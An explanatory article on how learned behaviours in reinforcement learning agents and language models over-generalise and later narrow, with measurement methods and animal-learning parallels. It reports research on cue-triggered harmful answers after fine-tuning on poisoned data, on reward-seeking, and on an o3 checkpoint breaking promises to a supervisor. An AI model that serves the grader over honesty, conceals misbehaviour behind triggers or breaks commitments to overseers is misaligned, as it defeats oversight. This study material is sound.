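# Over-generalisation and later narrowing of learned behaviours in reinforcement learning agents

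## What it means for a learned behaviour to widen and narrow

A language model that earns reward for correct answers learns to call a search tool on hard questions, and soon calls it on easy ones too. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which almost every attempt included a search by step 50, although the model could have answered some of the questions without one.

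In reinforcement learning, over-generalisation is the spread of a learned behaviour from situations where it earned reward to situations where it is useless, harmful or unwanted. The behaviour narrows when the agent later uses it less outside the situations where it earns reward. Narrowing does not always follow over-generalisation. Tang and colleagues describe a run in which redundant searching kept rising while the reward stayed the same, and they reduced it only by changing the reward.

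### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts, such as a game player or a chatbot) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

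$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The value function, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$.

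This arithmetic partly explains the needless searches. If $\gamma$ is 1 and only the final answer earns reward, a search that doesn't change that answer doesn't change the return.

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from attempts its current policy has just produced. The policy therefore partly determines the data the model learns from. Once nearly every attempt includes a search, training provides little evidence that skipping the search would have worked just as well.

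In a small problem, an agent can keep a table with one entry per state, and updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Larger problems have too many states to store in a table or even to visit, and *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) counts the inability to visit them all among the root causes of poor generalisation. Engineers therefore use a neural network as a function approximator, with the same parameters used for every state. Updating the network for one state also changes its output for many others. This lets an agent act sensibly in situations it has never met, but it also spreads behaviours to situations where nobody rewarded them.

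### The training stages of a language model

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the stages after pretraining, notes that the resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Three of those later stages matter for what follows.

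In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. The model makes no attempts of its own and receives no reward.

Reinforcement learning from a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those judgments, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the policy towards higher scores. People may have little direct involvement by this point. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the developers took only the prompts from a set of human comparisons and used a ready-made reward model to produce every score. They also lowered the scores of over-long answers whose raw score was positive,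 a small example of reward shaping (adding bonuses or penalties to guide learning).

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using this method because every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise treats reward models as proxies for the true objective.

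Different kinds of reward can let a behaviour spread in different ways. A reward model is a network with shared parameters, so a preference it learned on one type of prompt may affect its scores on another. A program that checks final answers scores them exactly, but its score reflects nothing else, including whether the model needed to search. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so an experiment that uses only supervised fine-tuning can show that a trained behaviour spreads, but not that reward would have spread it in the same way.

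### Scope, and the standard for where a behaviour belongs

A context is the situation in which an agent acts, which may be a state, a prompt, a type of task, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Formal work often uses the word more narrowly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a parameter that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the random seed that generates a game level. The broader sense is more useful here because a behaviour can spread between moments within a task as well as between tasks.

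The scope of a behaviour is the set of contexts in which an agent shows it, together with how often it shows it in each. If $p(c)$ is the probability of the behaviour in context $c$, the scope is the whole function $p$, and a single average over contexts throws away exactly the part of interest. The other terms follow from it:

- Widening is growth of the scope beyond the contexts in which the behaviour earned reward. (The spread ratio, which divides the behaviour's rise in an unrewarded context by its rise in the rewarded one, puts a number on this.)
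- Over-generalisation is widening into contexts where the behaviour is useless, costly or unwanted.
- Narrowing is a fall in the behaviour outside the rewarded contexts, relative to its rate inside them.
- Suppression is a fall everywhere that leaves the relative spread unchanged.

Designers usually want a learned behaviour to widen, and the first definition does not treat widening as a fault. The methods that Kirk and colleagues survey are meant to produce policies that work in situations outside their training. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a benchmark of generated video games, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then scored on the full range of levels. An agent that has learned to jump over pits in the 200 training levels should also jump over them in the rest.

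So widening turns into over-generalisation only against a stated standard of where the behaviour belongs. Korkmaz complains that research on generalisation lacks a commonly agreed meaning even for its central word. Kirk and colleagues do list "overgeneralisation" among several kinds of generalisation test, a usage they take from language research, where it concerns how a model handles exceptions to a rule. That is close to the sense used here, since an exception is a context that somebody has marked as out of bounds. ("Relative overgeneralization" in multi-agent learning is a different problem, in which agents that learn separately undervalue their best joint action and settle for a worse one, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain.)

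Researchers use different criteria to decide when a search is unnecessary. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a search as excessive when it does not improve the response. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, define tool overuse as a call made when the model's own knowledge suffices or when the call adds no information. Tang and colleagues test each question by sampling some attempts with search disabled and some with it enabled. If enough of the disabled attempts succeed, they classify the question as not needing search. If none of them succeeds and at least one enabled attempt does, they classify it as needing search. They leave all other questions undetermined and do not penalise the model for searching on them.

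These standards can conflict. Suppose a model gets a question right seven times in ten without search and eight times in ten with it. The search is fine by the first standard because it improves the response, but it may well be needless by Tang and colleagues' procedure, depending on where they set the threshold.

The line between appropriate and excessive use of a behaviour can also move while the behaviour stays the same. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, because the model had become more capable. A model that searched on every question throughout those 200 steps would have roughly doubled its needless searching without changing its behaviour. Any claim that a behaviour has over-generalised therefore needs to specify the point in training as well as the standard used.

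### Four things that look alike when a behaviour becomes rarer

Suppose a behaviour started from zero and widened, and a later test finds much less of it in the contexts where nobody wanted it. The agent may have learned where the behaviour belongs, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The rates below, in per cent, are invented to show the patterns.

| | Rewarded contexts seen in training | New contexts of the same kind | Ordinary unrewarded contexts | Unrewarded contexts with a cue from training |
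|---|---|---|---|---|
| After widening | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Learned discrimination | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Overfitting to the training contexts | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Suppression everywhere | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Concealment behind a cue | 90 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

A test confined to ordinary unrewarded contexts returns 10% in all four cases.

Learned discrimination is the outcome designers hope for: the behaviour stays where it pays, including in new contexts of that kind, and goes elsewhere. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) offers an example, a model that after reinforcement learning answered more questions correctly without searching and, on the paper's reading, kept search for unfamiliar ones. The rise in unaided correct answers is weak evidence taken alone, since better recall would produce it too. A comparison in *SAAS* is more telling. Tang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model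 with their own reward and with an earlier method, Search-R1. On TriviaQA, where the untrained model answers 55.7% of questions with no search at all, their version made 0.56 searches per question against 1.11. On Musique, where the untrained model manages only 8.8%, the two were nearly level, at 1.30 and 1.38. Most of the saving came where search was least needed. (This compares two trained models, so it does not follow one model through widening and back.)

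Overfitting also narrows a behaviour's scope, but the agent ties the behaviour to the particular contexts it trained on and drops it in new ones where it would have increased the return. The usual example is a game-playing agent that does well on its training levels and fails on levels from unseen random seeds. Kirk and colleagues report that such failures are common. The standard measure is the generalisation gap, the return on training contexts minus the return on test contexts. A small gap does not show that a policy is good, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap is also a poor measure of over-generalisation, because a model that searches needlessly on every question and still answers correctly loses no return in either training or test contexts.

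A blunt penalty tends to produce suppression. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to search calls, searching declined sharply, accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised run, and training collapsed at around step 250. They conclude that the model had stopped making searches it needed. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the loss of accuracy, but accuracy would probably not have fallen so far if the model had dropped only useless searches. Strictly, suppression also requires needed and unneeded searches to fall in the same proportion, which a drop in accuracy cannot establish.

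Concealment is the hardest to catch because the behaviour remains but the test lacks the cue that triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which, the ones with fish, contained poison. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions 0% of the time, but the rate was 8.7% when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, the overall rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

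Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they give no direct evidence about reward. They do show how concealment differs from discrimination. Concealment and discrimination both involve a behaviour that appears with one cue and disappears without it, but in discrimination the cue marks the contexts where the behaviour is useful. A fishing trip shares a theme with the poisoned recipes but does not make harmful advice useful. The harmful answers it prompted went well beyond cooking, so the behaviour had narrowed to one theme and widened within it. A tester has to include the cue to find this, which is easy for researchers who planted it but much harder for a developer who does not know what the training data contained.

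## How widening and narrowing are measured

To tell learned discrimination from overfitting, suppression or concealment, a researcher has to measure how often a behaviour occurs in several contexts and at several points in training. The minimum design includes a baseline from before training, the rewarded context, unrewarded contexts that differ from it to varying degrees, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

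For the model that learned to search, the rewarded context might be questions about obscure people, the near context questions about famous people, and the far context simple arithmetic. A baseline is needed because the model may already search occasionally in any of these contexts before training. Search rates also need to be measured at checkpoints during training, because searching that spread to arithmetic and then declined can end at the same rate as searching that never spread there.

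### The spread ratio

Let $p_t(c)$ be the rate of the behaviour in context $c$ at checkpoint $t$, with $t=0$ before training, and let $r$ be the rewarded context. The spread ratio is

$$S_t(c) = \frac{p_t(c) - p_0(c)}{p_t(r) - p_0(r)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the behaviour has increased as much in context $c$ as where it was rewarded, and a ratio of 0 means it has not increased in $c$. In the invented example below, training first widens the behaviour, and the last two rows show two ways the run could continue.

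| | Rewarded (%) | Near (%) | Far (%) | Near ratio | Far ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| After widening | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Then narrowing | 90 | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Or suppression | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

After widening, the near ratio is $(40-2)/(60-2) = 0.66$. In the narrowing row, the behaviour becomes more common where it is rewarded and nearly disappears elsewhere, so both ratios fall sharply. In the suppression row, every rate halves and the ratios barely change. They fall slightly because the 2% baseline does not halve. The far rate falls in both rows, so the far rate alone is not enough to distinguish narrowing from suppression.

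The behaviour need not be a yes-or-no event, and experiments with maze agents use a preference score between two goals instead of a rate. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, calculated a ratio similar to the spread ratio. They raised one trait at a time in three language models, by prompting or by training, and measured the effect on the rest of a set of 24 traits that included cooperation and power-seeking. The average shift in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the shift in the targeted one (median ratio 0.27). This figure can't serve as a benchmark for the spread ratio, which follows one behaviour across contexts, because it compares different traits and counts movement in either direction. Hunter and colleagues also dropped 24 of 240 runs because the targeted trait had hardly moved, and the same precaution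 applies to the spread ratio, since a ratio means little when its denominator is close to zero.

### Distance from the training example

"Near" and "far" need a definition that does not depend on the result. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, define distance by what a test problem shares with a training problem. They work with competitive programming, where a program either passes every test or fails. For each of 64 training problems they prepared tests at five levels:

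- D0 is the training problem itself, solved in Python.
- D1 is the same problem, solved in C++.
- D2 puts a new story around the same computation. One training problem asks whether a player can still cross a two-row maze as cells turn to lava and back; its D2 version asks whether a trolley can still cross two parallel railway lines as segments close and reopen.
- D3 is a different problem from the same family of algorithms. For the maze it is a question about the fewest buses needed to get between two cities.
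- D4 is a recent problem chosen without regard to the training problem.

Zhang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, reinforcement learning with a reward for passing all the tests, and in-context learning, which puts one solved problem in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning took 900 steps to solve about 60% of the training problems and reinforcement learning took 170, so a comparison after equal numbers of steps would have mixed up how much each method had learned with how widely it generalised. They therefore compared checkpoints with about the same score at D0, which they call matched memorisation. In-context learning has no checkpoints, so they used whatever D0 score its example produced.

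The table gives the share of attempts that passed, in per cent, for a 4-billion-parameter model at a D0 score of about 60%.

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, reference solutions | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, the model's own correct solutions | 60 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
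| In-context learning, matching example | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues also report a normalised gain, the improvement divided by the room that was left for it:

$$\text{Gain}_n(i) = \frac{r_i(\text{trained}) - r_i(\text{untrained})}{1 - r_i(\text{untrained})}$$

where $r_i$ is the pass rate at level $i$. At D1 reinforcement learning gained 39.0% and supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions 21.9%; at D2 the figures were 13.6% and 3.0%. In terms of the spread ratio, reinforcement learning comes out at roughly 0.9 and 0.3 on these two levels and supervised fine-tuning at 0.5 and 0.06.

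The errors suggest why. When the supervised model wrote C++, on average 17.6% of its programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to imitation having taught surface features of Python. At D2, where the familiar wording was gone, the supervised model chose an unsuitable algorithm almost as often as the untrained one.

Some of the apparent difference between training with reward and training by imitation probably comes from whose solutions the model learned from. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that the model had written itself kept most of the advantage at D3 and D4, with no reward in its training objective. At D1, however, it did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

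In-context learning generalised only to problems that matched the example in the prompt. Its performance held up when the story changed completely, but fell below the untrained model's when the example no longer matched the problem.

The results at D3 and D4 are the least secure. In a repeat of the experiment with 256 training problems, reinforcement learning kept its lead at D1 and had a smaller one at D2, but all methods converged at D3 and D4. The study also measures a skill that is meant to generalise. Studying over-generalisation with the same levels would require replacing the pass rate with the rate of an unwanted behaviour.

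### What the behaviour depends on

The rates of a behaviour across contexts show where it occurs, but not what it depends on. A habit tied to Python tasks should stay in Python tasks, whereas a habit of doing whatever the grader (the program or model that scores outputs) rewards could appear wherever there are signs of a grader, even if the task barely resembles the training problems.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. They alter these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, that treat a false claim as fact. They use this method instead of the simpler one of stating the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve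 the prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

Suppose the documents teach the model that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a one-line way to build a list in Python) over explicit loops, and the model starts to write more comprehensions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader. It may be trying to satisfy users, having concluded that they want comprehensions too. Or the documents may have made comprehensions more salient.

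This confusion appeared in early trials, in which the team took models it had trained to please one known authority and used documents to teach them a single authority's preference. Their behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an invented EU regulation required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

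The contrastive version teaches two opposed preferences at once and then swaps them. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ stands for comprehensions, $\neg f$ for loops, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the opposing authority. $R$ is the share of outputs that use comprehensions. Both copies receive similar amounts of text about comprehensions and about loops, so salience should affect both rates equally and cancel out in the gap between them. A model that serves users should produce a negative gap, because the documents now state that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards. A positive gap is therefore evidence that the model serves the grader.

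Højmark and colleagues tried the test on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Even so, the test gave the wrong result in a few cases where the answer was known.

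The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

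On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The team suspects that here too, so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this could have looked like a change in what the model serves.

The o3 results show a growing dependence on the grader and no later decline. They come from a single training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some evaluations than on others. A null result would be hard to interpret because, in more complex tasks, the models often failed to apply what they had learned from the documents.

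### Errors that imitate widening or narrowing

The spread ratio can fall even when the pass rate outside the rewarded context does not. In the supervised runs of Zhang and colleagues, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 42% to 69% between the earliest matched checkpoint and the latest, while the pass rate on the same problems in C++ rose from 41% to 44%. The spread ratio for C++ dropped from about 1.1 to 0.5 because the model kept memorising in Python, although it had lost nothing in C++. Narrowing also requires the rate outside the rewarded context to fall, so a study should report both rates alongside the ratio.

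Changes in percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%. Once a behaviour reaches 98% in the rewarded context, it can rise only two more points there, so its rate in other contexts can catch up merely because the rewarded rate has stopped rising. Both Højmark and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues therefore use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 on this scale, and a rise from 2% to 12% is 1.9. In the worked example, using log-odds changes the ratios but not the diagnosis. The ratios start at 0.81 and 0.58, fall to 0.28 and 0.07 under narrowing, and stay at 0.82 and 0.56 under suppression. When a behaviour almost never occurs, its log-odds are estimated from only a few events, and Højmark and colleagues report very wide uncertainty for one coding feature whose baseline was close to zero.

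Training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. In the Generalization Spectrum, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 13 points at D4, where the problems had no intended connection with the training problems, and by only 9 at D3. Much of the D4 gain must come from a general improvement at programming or at producing answers in the required form, and some of the gain at nearer levels presumably does too.

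A control model that goes through similar training without the target behaviour helps separate the effects of that behaviour from the effects of training in general. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on data that aimed at no trait in particular. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as training on a targeted trait typically shifted other traits, and the model refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. Without the control, a tester could have wrongly attributed these changes to the trait the training was meant to instil.

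Researchers also use control models to decide how large a difference must be to count. *A balloon effect* (2026) looks for traces of a planted trait, such as a love of ravens, in the numbers, punctuation and code that a model writes. It sets its thresholds for fine-tuned models using eight controls fine-tuned without a trait. These thresholds were 2 to 16 times higher than those for models that were only prompted, because separately trained models differ even without a planted trait. For code written by a fine-tuned Qwen model, a feature had to shift by almost 23 percentage points to count.

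Many behaviours are too loosely defined for a program to count, so researchers ask another language model to judge them. If the judge misses the same share of cases in every context, the spread ratio is unaffected, because the same factor appears in its numerator and denominator. If it misses more cases in far contexts than in the rewarded one, the behaviour will look narrower than it is. Hunter and colleagues had their judge first decide whether a response offered any evidence about the trait, and discarded those that did not, because an irrelevant answer could otherwise have been counted as a low score. A second judge rescored 1,200 responses, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's overall, but as low as 0.69 for single traits. Human raters made only spot checks. In the study's reinforcement learning runs, the same judge supplied both the reward and the final measurement,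 so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's quirks could have appeared to acquire a trait it lacked.

A test may also miss a behaviour because the context lacks something the behaviour needs. A coding habit, for example, cannot appear where nobody asks for code, and Højmark and colleagues checked that their tasks gave each feature frequent chances to appear. Misalignment that depends on a cue, such as the harmful advice triggered by a mention of fishing, should be tested with and without the cue. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports both tests for a variant of inoculation prompting, a method that labels an unwanted behaviour as acceptable during training so that it spreads less afterwards. In this variant the label is a specially trained word, and leakage is how much of the behaviour appears without that word. On one set of programming problems, leakage ranged from 0.044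 to 0.137 depending on which of four words the model had learned, but repeated training runs with one word differed by only 0.014, so error bars based on repeated runs alone would have missed most of the variation. Testers of released chatbots, who do not know the cue, can compare how often the behaviour appears with and without a system prompt and use automated prompt searches such as SURF.

The last error is to infer how a behaviour changed during training from the final checkpoint alone. Even two checkpoints can mislead if the measured quantity fluctuates between them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to successive checkpoints from a model's pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly along the series. Each result came from a separate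 fine-tuning run with a different starting checkpoint, so the series does not follow one behaviour under continued reward. But someone who compared only two of those checkpoints could have reported a steady rise or fall in misalignment, depending on the pair.

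## Experiments on animals

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes dogs that learned to salivate at a signal that came before food or acid. Dogs trained with a tone of 1,000 hertz also salivated at other tones, though less the further these were from 1,000 hertz. Pavlov called this the "period of generalization". With further training of the right kind, the response narrowed to the trained tone, a phase he called differentiation or specialisation.

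The dogs got the food or acid whether or not they salivated. Later experiments with pigeons are closer to reinforcement learning, because the birds had to peck to earn food.

### Pavlov's two phases

In an experiment by Anrep, one of Pavlov's co-workers, a touch on a dog's thigh signalled food. Touches at six other places on the same side of the body also made the dog salivate, and the amount of saliva fell gradually with distance from the thigh. Testing could change this pattern. Pavlov notes that if food followed the touch at every new place, the response became completely general, whereas if food never followed, the dog could start to learn to distinguish the new places from the thigh. The experimenters therefore alternated tests with and without food, or left two to three weeks between tests.

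Tang and colleagues trained a language model to search and did not lower its reward for needless searches, so its situation was much like that of a dog fed at every new place.

Pavlov once thought that repeatedly pairing the trained signal with food would eventually confine the response to that signal. He came to doubt this because more than a thousand pairings never produced complete differentiation. Presenting a similar signal without food produced complete differentiation quickly, sometimes after a single presentation. These unrewarded presentations are contrast experience, meaning training in contexts where the behaviour is possible but earns less reward than the alternative. Pavlov claimed only that repetition did not make differentiation complete, so repetition may still narrow a response somewhat.

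A tone close to the trained one often produced only a weak response at its first test. As the experimenters repeated the new tone without food, the response grew until it matched the response to the trained tone, then fell to zero. Pavlov thought the unfamiliar sound first set off an investigatory reaction, which interfered with salivation until the novelty wore off. A single early test would have made the response seem much more specific to the trained tone than it was.

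The difficulty of the contrast also mattered. One dog received food after a white circle and none after a pale grey one, and after 75 presentations of the grey circle it showed no sign of telling them apart. The experimenter then switched to a much darker grey and worked back through two intermediate shades to the original. The dog learned the difference within 20 presentations, counting all four greys. A second dog failed to distinguish a circle from a nearly circular ellipse after 70 presentations, then succeeded after 18 with the same gradual method. The failed training may have helped both dogs later, but the difference in the number of presentations is large.

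Responses generalised most when the outcome was delayed. With one to three minutes between signal and outcome, generalisation became permanent and extended from one sense to another. A dog that had learned to expect acid a minute after a touch also salivated after its first exposure to a cold stimulus and to a musical tone.

Pavlov explained the two phases by events in the cortex. He thought that excitation "irradiates" from the point that receives the signal, and that inhibition later overcomes it everywhere except at that point. He called the retreat of either process towards its origin "concentration". He inferred all this from measurements of salivation, and it is the least secure part of his work. But one observation behind it matters for any claim that a behaviour has narrowed. A dog had learned to salivate at a tone of 800 hertz and not at 812. When the experimenters added the sound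 of bubbling water or a smell, neither of which produced saliva by itself, the response to 812 temporarily returned. The wider response was therefore still there, and a stimulus unrelated to the original training could bring it out.

### Generalisation gradients in pigeons

A generalisation gradient is a curve showing how strongly an animal responds to stimuli that differ more and more from the trained one. Guttman and Kalish (1956), in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization*, measured it for colour. They trained four groups of pigeons to peck a lit key for food, each group with a different wavelength of light (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres). Food came at irregular intervals averaging one minute, so that the birds would keep pecking after the food stopped. In the test, the key showed 11 wavelengths in random order and pecking produced no food. Each group pecked most at its trained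 colour and progressively less on either side.

Guttman and Kalish expected steeper gradients for the colours that pigeons distinguish best, but did not find them. So the birds did not peck at other colours merely because they could not tell them from the training colour. The experiment shows generalisation but not later narrowing, because no colour went unrewarded until the test.

In *Effect of Discrimination Training on Auditory Generalization*, Jenkins and Harrison (1960) trained two groups of pigeons to peck for food. The first group heard a 1,000-hertz tone continuously. For the second, the tone went on and off, and pecking earned food only when it was on. The test used tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, as well as silence. The first group pecked about as much at any tone, and in silence, as at 1,000 hertz. The second group pecked most around 1,000 hertz and much less at distant tones. These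 birds had never heard another tone go unrewarded, so learning to distinguish the tone from silence was enough to narrow the range of tones they responded to strongly.

Later work with pigeons repeated the flat gradient and traced it partly to the lit key, which was present whenever the birds earned food and weakened the tone's influence. This helps to explain why the same kind of training without contrast gave Guttman and Kalish a clear gradient for colour, which was on the key the birds were pecking, but gave Jenkins and Harrison almost none for pitch.

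More reward alone can slightly widen a behaviour. In an experiment where food came once every four minutes on average, pigeons pecked more at test and had slightly flatter relative generalisation gradients if they had been trained until their pecking was stable rather than for ten sessions. The effect of prolonged training seemed to depend on how often food came, so longer training does not always have this effect.

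Generalisation can also narrow without a second, unrewarded stimulus. *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS* describes 30 pigeons that learned to peck at a vertical line over 14 days. Just before the test, two groups saw the line repeatedly without earning food, and their generalisation gradients were steeper than those of birds that went straight to the test. Unrewarded pecking, which also occurs in training with a second stimulus, may matter more than the second stimulus itself.

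In *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, Hanson (1959) trained pigeons to peck at a colour of 550 nanometres for food. Four groups also saw a second colour, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group, and earned nothing for pecking at it. A control group had no second colour. In the test, the control birds pecked most at 550. The other groups had steeper gradients, and birds whose unrewarded colour was close to 550 pecked most at about 540, on the side away from the unrewarded colour. Their highest rate also exceeded that of the control birds.

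After training with an unrewarded colour on one side of the rewarded colour, the birds almost stopped pecking at colours on that side. On the other side, they pecked more at a colour that had never earned them food than at the rewarded colour. This displacement is called peak shift, and Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as a consistent finding in animal learning. It complicates the idea of narrowing because the birds' strongest response also moved to a new colour.

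### Why the peak moves

Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that reward builds a gradient of excitation around the rewarded stimulus, non-reward builds a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded one, and the animal responds to the difference. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes both gradients as bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves. Take an invented case with food at 550 nanometres, none at 560, and a response strength of

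$$R(x) = 100\,e^{-(x-550)^2/450} - 80\,e^{-(x-560)^2/450}$$

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| 540 | 80 | 33 | 47 |
| 550 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 570 | 41 | 64 | −23 |

The peak moves to 540 because inhibition reduces the response at 550 by 64 but the response at 540 by only 33. If the baseline is zero, the contrast training raises the spread ratio at 540 from 0.8 to 1.3 and lowers the ratio at 560 from 0.8 to zero. Training on one contrast has therefore narrowed the behaviour towards 560 and widened it towards 540.

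The same arithmetic puts the lowest response at 570 in the table, beyond the unrewarded colour. Pigeons given food at 550 and none at 574 likewise pecked least at 586. The account also predicts that unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel each other's effect on the peak. Splitting the inhibition equally between 540 and 560 gives responses of 24, 36 and 24 at 540, 550 and 560, with the peak back at 550. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning with such a two-sided design, cites an earlier experiment on people that found no shift.

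Simple subtraction can only lower the response, so it cannot explain why Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than the control birds did at any stimulus. Animals often respond more to a rewarded stimulus once another goes unrewarded, an effect called behavioural contrast, which Spence's subtraction does not account for. Two experiments in *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons* supported John Pearce's later development of Spence's idea, but only after a change to Pearce's rule for the gradient's shape.

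A rival account is that the learner picks up a relation between the stimuli, such as "the greener one is rewarded". A learner that used only this rule would respond at least as much to each greener colour, so its responses would have no peak. *When time matters* describes a version for people in which some participants follow the relation and others go by similarity, and a peak shift appears when the group includes both. This version also predicts no shift when there are unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one, because no simple relation then separates rewarded from unrewarded stimuli. The two-sided experiments therefore cannot decide between the accounts.

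Hanson's pigeons pecked less at colours well beyond 540 nm, which generalisation gradients explain better than a pure rule does. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that researchers still dispute whether non-human animals generalise by relations at all. Livesey and McLaren found that human participants generalised by physical similarity at first, then by a rule they could state as the test gave them more information. A behaviour tied to a relation can extend to stimuli far outside the range used in training.

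### Shepard's law

Gradients from different experiments are hard to compare, since a step of ten nanometres may look large in one part of the spectrum and small in another. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, replaced physical units with psychological distance. His method places stimuli in a space such that one curve relates the distance between any two of them to the probability that a response learned to one will occur to the other. That curve is approximately

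$$g(x,y) = e^{-d(x,y)}$$

where $d$ is the distance. A stimulus one unit away gets 37% of the response, and one two units away gets 14%.

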